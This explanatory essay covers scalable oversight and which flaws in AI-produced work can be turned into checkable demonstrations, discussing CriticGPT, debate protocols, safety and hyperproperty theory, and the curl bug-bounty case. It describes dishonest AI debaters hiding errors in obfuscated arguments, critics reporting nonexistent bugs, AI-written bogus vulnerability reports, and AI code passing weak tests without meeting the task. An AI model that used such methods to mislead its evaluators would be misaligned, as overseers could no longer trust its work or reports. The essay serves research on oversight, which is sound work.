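# Which deep flaws in AI-produced work cannot be turned into reproducible demonstrations?

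## What is a reproducible demonstration of a flaw, and why do evaluators want one?

A reproducible demonstration of a flaw is a procedure or object that an evaluator can run or check, with the same result each time, to confirm that the flaw is real without having to trust whoever found it. Examples include a failing software test and a counterexample to a supposed theorem. Such demonstrations matter for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now produce more programs, proofs and research reports than people can read, and the work is often too difficult for the people who must approve it to have done themselves.

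Someone has to judge AI-produced work, because users need to know whether to rely on it and developers use human judgments in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Training can therefore reward mistakes that raters overlook. One response is to have a second AI system, the critic, look for flaws in the first system's work, and to ask a person or a weaker AI system, the evaluator, whether each alleged flaw is real. Researchers call methods of this kind scalable oversight. This helps only where judging an allegation is easier than judging the work. Critics make mistakes, some might mislead on purpose, and an evaluator who cannot follow a program may also be unable to follow a critic's explanation of it.

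### From an allegation to an input anyone can run

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticise code. In one small example, ChatGPT had to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. Its solution converted the path to full form and raised an error if the resulting text did not begin with `/safedir`. CriticGPT wrote that this test is insecure because users could get around it with symbolic links or similarly named directories, and it recommended the library function `os.path.commonpath` instead.

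So far this is an allegation in words, and to judge it the evaluator has to know what the prefix test compares and how operating systems name directories. Conversion means turning the allegation into a demonstration that the evaluator can check. Here it begins with a search for a path that lies outside `/safedir` although its text starts with those characters. A neighbouring directory with a longer name will do. The next step is to put a file there and ask the function for it:

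```
from pathlib import Path
Path("/safedir_private").mkdir(exist_ok=True)
Path("/safedir_private/salaries.txt").write_text("secret")
print(get_file_object("/safedir_private/salaries.txt").read())
```

The last line prints "secret", but a correct function would have raised an error. The path in that line is the witness, the concrete object inside the demonstration. Security researchers call a short program like this a proof of concept. The evaluator needs to know only that files outside `/safedir` are off limits, not why the code fails. Converting the flaw into a demonstration, which includes finding the witness, building the test, running it and checking the result, takes a few minutes.

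The remark about symbolic links can also be turned into a reproducible demonstration. A symbolic link is a directory entry that points to a file somewhere else. If `/safedir` contains a link to a file outside it, the function opens that file. It still does so after a programmer switches to `os.path.commonpath`, which also compares only the text of paths and does not follow links. Someone who trusted the critique and applied the suggested repair would have left this hole open, and rerunning the link test would have revealed it.

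CriticGPT's other comments on the same code were that the function opens files only for reading and that its error messages might leak information. McAleese and colleagues note that the critique overstates the severity of these issues. The task never asked for write access, so no input can make the function fail the task for lacking it. In another of their samples, about encryption, at least one of CriticGPT's comments describes a bug that does not exist. The true and false comments are equally fluent, and a reader who knows little cryptography can't tell which are which. Evaluators want a demonstration mainly because it lets them tell a good allegation from a bad one without the critic's expertise.

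Evaluators can also re-run a reproducible demonstration after the work changes, to check whether the flaw remains. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether a reviewer's concern still applied to later versions of a program. A common shortcut, treating a concern as resolved once someone has edited the line in question, wrongly marked 72.9% of the still-present concerns as resolved. Re-running witnesses reduced this rate to between 11% and 13%. The programs were small and the revision histories artificial, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to real projects.

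### Claims, witnesses and what their absence means

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, put these ideas into formal terms. In their definition a critique consists of a claim about an answer *a* to a question *q*, together with a witness *w* that is sufficient for someone else to evaluate the claim. That someone is a verifier, who has a fixed budget *B* and applies a procedure Check(*w*; *q*, *a*, *B*) with three possible results:

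- Upheld: the witness is valid.
- Rejected: the witness is not valid.
- Unresolved: the verifier could not settle the matter within the budget.

A domain is witness-admitting if incorrect answers in it have witnesses, meaning evidence of an error that a verifier can confirm from a local excerpt of the answer. Examples include a failing test, an algebraic mistake in a particular step, and two passages that contradict each other. A verifier does not need to check an entire fifty-page proof to see that line 12 does not follow from line 11.

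If the verifier upholds a witness, the answer is wrong, but the lack of an upheld witness shows only that the answer survived these critics under this verifier and this budget. Marro and colleagues call a surviving answer critique-resilient, and they accept that a stronger critic may later refute it. They also let critics object that an answer is too obscure to check within the budget. An upheld objection counts against the answer, so an answerer cannot win by writing something unreadable.

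An upheld witness proves an error only if the verifier never upholds an invalid one, a condition that is assumed without proof. In the file-path case the condition is easy to meet because a computer does the checking. In mathematics the witness may be a paragraph about a doubtful step, so whether the condition holds depends on the reader's competence. Such a witness is not a demonstration in the strict sense. The result "unresolved" also deserves some suspicion, because it includes both real flaws whose witnesses take too much effort to check and nonsense that is merely hard to refute.

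They tried the scheme on eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 branches of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it, which gave 2,464 question-answer pairs. Removing defective questions left 1,897 pairs, and critics alleged an error in 618 of the answers. A panel of models with no part in the dispute unanimously upheld 566 of those allegations. Only 44 cases went to human judges with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science. Even claims about a single step take time to check. The human judges spent about 90 hours on 186 claims, including those from pilot runs, or roughly half an hour each.

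The rankings of the models hardly changed when weak models replaced people as the final judges, but people had decided too few cases for the substitution to make much difference. A comparison using a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as the reference gives stronger evidence. GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet its verdicts as a critic agreed with the reference 95.3% of the time. Across all eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while agreement on critiques ranged only from 88% to 96%. GPT-5.4 can itself make errors, but they are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. In mathematics, at least, a system can recognise a specific mistake in work that it could not have produced.

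The data also show that an answer can be wrong without any critic having demonstrated it. Among 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 160 were incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong. Many of the incompatible pairs included GPT-3.5, whose pairs had incompatibility rates of 14.5% to 18.3%, compared with at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. The low rate for the strongest models is only partly reassuring, because two answers can agree and share a mistake.

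### Recognising a flaw and putting it into words

A critic has to state a flaw before it can supply a reproducible demonstration of it, and early work found that models may fall short even at stating the flaw. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. For part of the experiment, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for reviewers without them, so even with help they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

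Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model: producing an answer, recognising that an answer is poor, and explaining what is wrong with it. To put these on one scale, they generated two answers and kept the better one, judged either by the model's own score or by how serious a problem its critique had identified, with people checking whether the critique was valid. If choosing by score gives better answers, the model can recognise more than it can explain. Choosing by score did give better answers for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but choosing by critique gave better answers for addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap did not narrow as models grew. Saunders and colleagues concluded that large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques. They also acknowledge that a model might recognise a careless writer's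 style and mark the answer down without detecting any flaw in it.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some later support. Its experiments planted errors in models' written reasoning, and the models often still reached the right final answer, as if they had silently noticed the error. When the mistakes were the models' own, they recovered less than 2% of the time. Newer systems can thus recognize an error without saying so, but an evaluator cannot count on this for the mistakes that matter in practice.

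CriticGPT came out of the same line of work at OpenAI. McAleese and colleagues wanted bugs whose existence nobody could dispute, so they paid contractors to insert subtle errors into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each error as a reviewer would. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used the rankings to train CriticGPT. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about fifty minutes per example and could run the code. The paper charts these shares without giving exact numbers, but it does give a figure for the hardest tenth of cases, where a separate classifier was most confidently wrong about whether anyone had tampered with the code. In those cases, critics still caught the inserted bug about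 54% of the time. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

Models reported imaginary or trivial problems much more often than people did, and teams of a person and CriticGPT fell in between. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Raters agreed far more on whether a critique had named a particular known bug than on whether it was complete or full of nitpicks, as one would expect if a concrete error is easier to judge than general quality.

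In a less prominent experiment in the same paper, contractors had twenty minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a difficult programming problem, without running any code. Critiques did not help them significantly. The incorrect solution had already failed an automatic test suite, so a reproducible demonstration of its flaw existed, but the critics, an early version with one critique per solution, could not find the bug.

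All of this concerns errors confined to one place. McAleese and colleagues say that real bugs can span many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and that they did not study such cases. OpenAI's own summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also leaves "dispersed errors" to future work.

### What followed CriticGPT

Later reviewers can do more than read. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, call CriticGPT unsuitable for practical deployment and describe a successor at OpenAI that can search a whole code repository and execute programs. Both abilities helped it to catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. They judge a finding by its expected value to the person who receives it:

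P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A demonstration improves this sum by making findings easy to verify and by weeding out incorrect ones before anyone reads them. The formula leaves out the work of building the demonstration, which for a deep flaw may take more effort than anything else. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments. That figure measures usefulness and doesn't show how many of the ignored comments were true.

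Some researchers now insist on executable evidence; *TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, demands a test for every issue that the auditor reports. How many written criticisms can meet such a demand? Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, tried to convert comments by human reviewers into tests that fail on the original code and pass on the corrected version. In one case a reviewer had pointed out that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash on the malformed input `[1]`. The resulting test passes in `[1]` and requires the answer "false". Here is how many comments remained after each stage:

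| Stage | Comments remaining |
|---|---|
| Initial collection | 1,313 |
| A language model judged the issue objectively verifiable | 595 |
| A language model wrote a test that failed before the fix and passed after it | 481 |
| A coding agent could resolve the issue from the comment alone | 234 |

Comments dropped out for different reasons. Many of the 718 lost at the start were questions or praise that alleged no flaw, while losses at the last stage reflected the skill of the repairing agent. The kind of test matters more than the number of tests. Only 42 of the final 234 run the code and check its behaviour; the other 192 inspect the source for a particular change. One reviewer wanted to replace a field limited to 200 characters with a text field that had no length limit, and the test for that comment checks whether the word "TextField" appears in the source. It gives the same result every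 time, but it shows only that the programmer did not adopt the reviewer's remedy. A test that entered overlong text and found that the program failed to store it would have shown the flaw itself.

### Explanation and demonstration

An explanation of a flaw requires the evaluator to understand why the work is wrong, while a demonstration requires only that they know what the work was supposed to do and see that it does something else. CriticGPT's comment about prefixes is an explanation, and the four lines of Python above demonstrate the same flaw. The explanation is still useful because it shows a programmer where to fix the code.

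Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions with AI advice only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Their standard example is a maze. A person told only that a route exists must trust the AI system or solve the maze, but if the system draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds. Fok and Weld tabulate 29 experimental results. In five of them the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed an advantage attributable to the explanation, and some of the studies they review found that explanations made people trust wrong advice more. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern is consistent with their theory but is not an independent test of it.

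An explanation that points to evidence falls between the two. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people relied on wrong advice no more when an explanation quoted relevant passages than when there was no explanation. In earlier studies, by contrast, free-standing summaries had led readers into errors. The paper also warns that selective quotation could be highly persuasive. A reader can confirm that each quoted passage is genuine and still not know what the critic left out.

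A deep flaw is one that matters to the purpose of the work but does not appear as a local error that an evaluator can easily check. A software architecture can pass every test today and still make each later change harder. A statistical analysis may mislead even though its arithmetic is correct, and an experiment may have a design that could not answer its question whatever the data showed. A report can leave out the most important consideration even if every sentence in it is true. A program or a model can contain a hidden trigger, a rare condition under which it behaves badly while it behaves well everywhere else. Some input or situation would then expose the flaw, but the evaluator does not know where to look for it. Some decisions have consequences that appear only years later. Others rest on a misjudgment about values, and it is unclear what an evaluator could run to show that. Depending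 on the flaw, a demonstration may be easy, difficult, possible only given some assumption, or impossible.

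## What decides whether a flaw can be demonstrated at all?

Whether anyone can demonstrate a flaw depends partly on exactly what the critic alleges. One crash proves that a program can crash, but not that it crashes too often. The allegations below differ in logical form, and each form requires a different kind of evidence.

| Allegation | Logical form | What a witness would have to be | Example |
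|---|---|---|---|
| "Some input fails" | There is an input with a wrong result | That one input | A shop's program charges a negative price for an empty basket |
| "It never recovers" | A required event fails to happen, forever | No finite run is enough | A phone app loses its connection and never reconnects |
| "The output leaks a secret" | Visible output changes when only the secret changes | Two runs to compare | A login page replies "wrong password" to account holders and "unknown user" to everyone else |
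| "It fails too often" | The failure rate exceeds a limit | A sample of runs | A speech recogniser mishears more than 2% of words |
| "A better option existed" | There is an alternative that scores higher | The alternative itself | A van drives 80 km when a 60 km route serves the same addresses |
| "It weighs the wrong things" | The work's priorities differ from the right ones | A standard, and a case that breaches it | A report on hospital equipment ranks price above patient safety |

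### Claims about a single run

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave an exact account of why a finite record can prove that an input fails but not that a program never recovers. They treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of executions. A safety property forbids some "bad thing", such as stopping with a wrong answer. A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually, such as stopping at all. In symbols, a property P belongs to these classes if:

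```
Safety:     ∀σ ∈ S^ω :  σ ∉ P  ⇒  ∃i ≥ 0  ∀β ∈ S^ω :  σ[i]β ∉ P
Liveness:   ∀α ∈ S*  ∃β ∈ S^ω :  αβ ∈ P
```

S^ω is the set of infinite sequences of states, S* is the set of finite ones, σ[i] is the first i states of σ, and αβ is α followed by β. According to the safety line, every execution that violates P reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy P. An evaluator can replay the finite record of states up to that point. According to the liveness line, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P. For example, a log of an app that has been offline for a month is consistent with the app reconnecting tomorrow.

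Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a sorting program is correct if it never returns a wrongly ordered list (safety) and always returns something (liveness). A critic who says the program "doesn't work" therefore has to say which part fails. A wrongly ordered list proves a safety failure, but a program still running after an hour doesn't prove a liveness failure, because it may only be slow.

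There are two ways around this obstacle. One is to set a deadline. "The app reconnects within 60 seconds" is a safety property, so a 61-second log can refute it, but the evaluator must accept 60 seconds as the right limit. The other is to reason about the program as well as watch it. If a deterministic program receives no further input and returns to exactly the same state as before, it will repeat the same loop forever. A record of the repeated state, together with that argument, demonstrates that the program never recovers. This is consistent with Alpern and Schneider's definitions, which concern what executions alone can reveal. This method doesn't always work, because a program that keeps using more memory may never repeat a state, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

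### Claims about several runs

A leak usually doesn't show in one run. There is nothing wrong with a login page that replies "unknown user". The flaw appears when an evaluator makes the same login attempt twice, once with the account in the database and once without it, and gets two different messages. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, extended the theory to flaws like this. They model a system as the set T of all its possible runs, and define a hyperproperty as a set of such sets:

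```
An ordinary property P:   T satisfies P if T ⊆ P
A hyperproperty H:        T satisfies H if T ∈ H
```

An evaluator can approve runs one at a time under an ordinary property. Under a hyperproperty, whether a run is acceptable may depend on which other runs the system allows. Clarkson and Schneider then replace the finite run in the older definitions with M, a finite set of finite runs, and write M ≤ T if every run in M is the beginning of some run in T:

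```
Hypersafety:     ∀T :  T ∉ H  ⇒  ∃M :  M ≤ T  and  ∀T' : (M ≤ T' ⇒ T' ∉ H)
Hyperliveness:   ∀M  ∃T :  M ≤ T  and  T ∈ H
```

A hyperproperty is k-safety if k runs are always enough to expose a violation. For example, a rule against leaks might require that two runs that start out looking the same to a member of the public keep looking the same. This rule is 2-safety, because a pair of runs is enough to expose any breach. Clarkson and Schneider proved that checking a k-safety hyperproperty amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. A test for a leak can therefore be a short program that runs two copies of the system and compares their visible output.

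Some witnesses need many more runs. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and outputs at most one share per run. A critic then needs at least k runs to show that the system gives away the whole secret. Since k can be any number, no fixed number of runs is enough for every such system.

Other leaks have no finite witness. One rule requires that a program's possible outputs be the same whatever the secret is. A program that picks at random between printing 0, printing 1 and printing the secret bit obeys this rule, while a program that always prints the secret bit breaks it. Yet any log from the leaking program could also have come from the harmless one. The programs differ in what the leaking one can never output, and nobody can tell from a log of what happened that something else was impossible. Clarkson and Schneider prove that such rules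 about possible outputs are never hypersafety.

They classify the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second as hyperliveness, because enough additional fast responses could always bring the average down. The allegation that a system "fails too often" is also about an average. A sample can make it very probable, with a known risk of error, provided that the sampled cases resemble those the system will meet in use. Saving the sample and the random seed lets others reproduce the calculation exactly, but the risk of error remains, and the result still depends on that resemblance.

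### Claims about alternatives and standards

To show that an AI system missed a better option, a critic normally has to produce one. If the system planned a delivery route, a shorter route is ideal evidence because anyone can add up the distances. But the evaluator must also agree that distance is the right measure. If the longer route avoids a school at closing time, the shorter one may not be better.

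Marro and colleagues note that existence claims without a constructive proof lack witnesses in their sense. The board game Chomp is an example. Players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar of chocolate, and whoever takes the poisoned corner square loses. The first player can always win on a board of more than one square. If taking only the corner square opposite the poison would lose to some reply, the first player could have opened with that reply instead. This argument proves that a winning opening exists without identifying it. A critic could therefore be certain that an AI player's losing opening was a mistake without being able to say what the AI should have played.

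Marro and colleagues also place subjective evaluation among the areas that lack witnesses. A critic can't show that a report weighs the wrong things until somebody states the right weights. If the hospital in the table has a written rule that safety comes before price, one pair of machines that the report ranks in the wrong order is a witness. If it has no such rule, the report's author can accept the critic's description of the ranking and still disagree that it is a flaw.

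### Errors that nobody can locate

In other cases a witness exists but is infeasible to find. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Imagine an AI system that argues that the number has no prime factors because:

1. It has no prime factor less than X.
2. It has no prime factor greater than X.

At least one of these statements is false. A factor would be conclusive evidence, because an evaluator could confirm it with a single division. But a critic who could always tell which statement was false could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and known methods for factoring such large numbers would take impractically long.

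The critic can still refute the conclusion in another way. By a theorem of Fermat, if *n* is an odd prime, then dividing 2 to the power *n* − 1 by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the Python command `pow(2, 90, 91)` gives 64, so the evaluator knows that 91 is not prime without learning that 91 = 7 × 13. The same calculation takes a fraction of a second for a 617-digit number. Showing that a conclusion is wrong can therefore be much easier than finding the mistaken step. Barnes and Christiano themselves doubt that the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, since an honest critic could point out that proving a primality test correct is far easier than factoring.

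Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and each repeatedly challenges a part of the other's argument until the dispute narrows to a question simple enough for a human to judge. Barnes and Christiano tested the idea with human debaters on physics questions, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

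To build such an argument, the debater starts from the answer to be defended and picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be strong enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help to prove the answer. The debater then defends the sub-claim in the same way, and so on. If the original answer was wrong, the argument soon contains several false assumptions, but the debater doesn't know which ones. The opponent can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. An honest debater with a long, correct argument faces the same objection from a dishonest opponent, and in both cases nearly every step the judge checks is sound.

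Honest arguments were not much easier to judge. In two that Barnes and Christiano published for comparison, the debaters had written out about 30 steps and were less than halfway through. To side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. They concluded that an evaluator can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or if it would take many errors to overturn. They also believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. An expert may rightly be 90% sure of something from long experience but unable to write down a case that a layperson could verify.

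Obfuscation can be unintentional. Mathematicians have accepted some incorrect proofs for years, and an AI system that believes a long argument can be just as unable to find the bad step as one that wrote the argument to deceive.

### What the debate theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by making a debater write out the whole argument. Suppose checking an answer takes T steps, some of which call for a human judgment. One debater publishes all T steps, the opponent points to one it considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. An honest debater does work proportional to T log T and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge makes a fixed number of human judgments, however large T is. The method is "doubly efficient" because it keeps both workloads manageable.

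The theorem assumes that a complete argument exists in steps a sufficiently patient person could check, and that the AI systems can accurately predict what human judges would say. Because every step is written down, an honest critic can find the error by reading through the argument. The method cannot handle conclusions whose full justification is too long to write down.

People also disagree with one another, so the same paper covers judgments that vary at random. This case requires the further assumption that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probabilities of the human answers shift by at most ε, the probability of the final result shifts by less than Kε. The number of human judgments is then proportional to K², and the honest debater wins at least three-fifths of the time, a margin that repetition can widen. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine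 helps students learn. One system excludes a study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If the other system objects, human raters look at the study, and the first system wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

"A fixed number" can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge has to detect a discrepancy of one part in 600, which takes about 20 million human judgments. Constants in proofs are often far larger than necessary, so a practical system might need far fewer judgments, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the number would be small.

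A newer method, prover-estimator debate, still avoids the need to write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large code change. The dispute narrows from a function's result to a library's behaviour, and finally to whether the production system runs the library version described in the documentation. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code. Under doubly-efficient debate, the programmer would have needed to document in advance how and why every part of the code works.

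In prover-estimator debate, one system, the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the process repeats until a human judge settles the last question. If the prover has hidden one error among *q* sub-claims and neither side knows where, the estimator can give each sub-claim a 1/*q* chance of being false. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 1/*q*, the prover gains almost nothing, and the estimator can win without finding the error.

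Honest provers need arguments that don't collapse when a few sub-claims turn out to be wrong. The paper defines this with a number ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a critic would have to overturn one-sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, before the majority changed, which gives ρ = 4. A proof with 1,000 steps, all of which must be correct, has ρ = 1,000. With *d* levels of sub-claims, the main theorem guarantees:

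```
An honest prover with a stable argument:   expected reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)
Any prover, on average over questions:     expected reward ≤ P(its answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η
```

The first line holds for nearly all questions if the prover can also answer every sub-claim correctly. The second needs neither stability nor answerable sub-claims, and the estimator can reduce the error term η by using more computing power. A prover that often gives wrong answers therefore earns less than an honest one with a stable argument. But if only a fragile argument is available, the prover loses even if its answer is correct.

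The result is also limited because the estimator's workload grows exponentially with *q*, so each claim must split into only a few parts. The proof shows that a good estimator of manageable size exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, and in practice training would have to find one without them. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version by changing the definition of stability. Most importantly for an evaluator, the method gives a prover an incentive to answer correctly without necessarily producing a witness. The estimator can defeat a bad argument by giving suitably uncertain estimates, and nobody learns which step was wrong.

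*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for the same stable problems. The critic can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks a sub-claim at random to pursue. Suppose a system says that two-thirds of papers support a statistical assumption when in truth most don't. It must then have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers it counts as supportive, and checking a few of those at random will probably expose an error. If it says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single misdescribed paper could change the conclusion, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. But under the rules, the system loses for relying on such a fragile argument.

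With *d* levels, each attempt has at least a 1 in ρ^*d* chance of reaching a false sub-claim that the human judge can recognise. If each claim rests on 99 papers or similar items, ρ = 4 and there are three levels, the chance is at least 1 in 64, even though the full tree has 970,299 branches. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them. Better debate rules would therefore not make the error fundamentally easier to find in fragile arguments built on such judgments.

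A judge may not need a second AI system if the work is robust. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. They consider computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers is wrong. A judge can then question a single untrusted system and spot-check a number of answers proportional to 1/ε, provided the system lacks the computing power to break the cryptography involved. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

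Computer-checked proofs are a partial exception, because a machine can verify a million fragile steps as reliably as ten. Prover-estimator debate could therefore leave mathematical sub-claims to a proof checker such as Lean, as its inventors suggest, and reserve debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This doesn't help with long chains of human judgments in which one mistake is enough to ruin the conclusion.

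### Which part of a demonstration costs the most?

The cost of converting an allegation into a demonstration has four parts:

conversion cost = finding the witness + building the test + running it + checking the result

Finding an error and checking it can take vastly different amounts of work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures only the checking, by counting how many bits of a debate the judge must read. For a circuit with *s* logic gates, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. That is about 33 bits for a billion gates, and most of them give the location of the alleged error. But the debaters in this model have unlimited computing power, so the count leaves out the work of finding the error.

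In the RSA example, finding a factor takes nearly all of the effort. Given a factor, someone could build, run and check the test in less than a minute total.

Suppose a web server fails to release 4 kilobytes of memory after each request. A critic reading the code sees the missing instruction at once. The test is also easy to build, since a short script can send requests and record when the server crashes. But if the server has 8 gigabytes of spare memory and receives one request per second, it takes about 24 days to crash, so almost all of the time goes into running the test.

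The critic could send requests a thousand times as fast and crash the server in about 35 minutes. The evaluator would then have to assume that the server handles memory the same way at both speeds. It might not, for example if a clean-up routine runs every night. So a critic can sometimes shorten a demonstration by relying on an additional assumption.

Two demonstrations that take the same total effort can place very different burdens on the evaluator, depending on how that effort is split between finding a witness and checking it. Finding one mostly uses the critic's computing time, which becomes cheaper as AI systems improve, while checking it may take hours of a human expert's attention.

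### Four verdicts

Four verdicts describe how far an allegation is open to demonstration:

- **Demonstrable at low cost:** a critic can find a witness and an evaluator can check it within an ordinary review, in minutes or a few hours. The two login attempts are an example.
- **Demonstrable at high cost:** a workable procedure exists, but at least one of the four parts takes much more time, money or expertise than a review allows. The 24-day test of the server belongs here.
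- **Demonstrable only given an assumption:** the test settles the matter only for someone who accepts a premise that the test itself can't establish. Examples are a 60-second deadline, a sample that represents real use, and a rule that safety comes before price.
- **Not demonstrable:** no witness exists, or one exists but no known method could find it with realistic resources. A hidden error in an obfuscated argument may belong here, and better methods could later move it to another class.

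If a demonstration requires a lot of resources and also needs an assumption, it falls under the assumption verdict, because putting more resources into the same test would not make the assumption true. "Not demonstrable" doesn't mean that the allegation is false or even doubtful. The Chomp player's mistake, for example, is certain even though the critic can't name the better move.

Whether a flaw can be demonstrated can depend on how the critic words the allegation. An evaluator who can only watch an app may be unable to demonstrate that "the app never reconnects", but can confirm in about a minute that "the app was still offline after 60 seconds". Confirming the narrower allegation doesn't prove the original one, because the app might still reconnect after five minutes.

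## What is lost when only demonstrated flaws count?

Some evaluators count an alleged flaw only if the critic supplies a demonstration. This saves them from investigating problems that don't exist, but they also dismiss real flaws that nobody has managed to demonstrate.

### The rule in use

*TestJack*, the benchmark audit mentioned earlier, includes this rule in its instructions to the AI agent that looks for flaws. If the agent reports a problem without a test that exposes it, the problem becomes a "note" and cannot be rated high severity. The test must fail on the submitted program, and the agent must show that the test's expected result is correct, preferably by running it on the benchmark's reference solution. A second agent then rejects tests that check for anything the task did not require.

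The audit covered 4,487 AI-written submissions that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks, and it refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. One task was to make Navidrome, a music server, record each album's image files, which requires a new column in its database. One submission never created the column but still passed, because the official test checked only whether the server detected an image in a folder. TestJack's test set up a temporary database and checked for the column, which was missing.

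The agent also grades each submission from A to F on qualities such as maintainability and security, but a bad grade cannot refute a submission, so a program with serious quality defects can still receive the verdict "sound, low quality". If the reference solution lacks something the task requires, a correct test for that requirement fails on the reference, and TestJack discards the test. If the task only implies a requirement and most models skip it, TestJack attributes the failure to the task's wording. The paper acknowledges that some of these requirements may be clear but widely ignored, so the audit can leave uncounted a mistake that most models share. The headline figures count refuted submissions and leave out the notes, so they don't show how many real flaws were excluded.

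Curl, free software for transferring data over the internet, shows why evaluators might accept these losses. From April 2019, the project paid people who reported security flaws. AI systems later made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that did not exist, and these reports overwhelmed the small team of maintainers. In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*, curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the reports took a mental toll and that debunking them sometimes took a long time.

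LWN describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned offenders could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them to the code-hosting site GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

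All of these measures try to change who reports and why, while a demonstration rule would shift the work of checking from volunteers to reporters. An AI system can write a plausible report in seconds, but a volunteer may need hours to find out that it is wrong. Under the rule, the reporter would have to find an input that works before anyone else spends time on the claim. A ban on AI-written reports would have been a cruder filter, because Stenberg also knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, as Tsai notes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. But the rule would not have met all of Stenberg's complaints. Stenberg wrote that some reporters twist whatever they find into a critical vulnerability, and a working demonstration proves only that the reported behavior occurs, not how serious it is.

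### Flaws that set off no alarm

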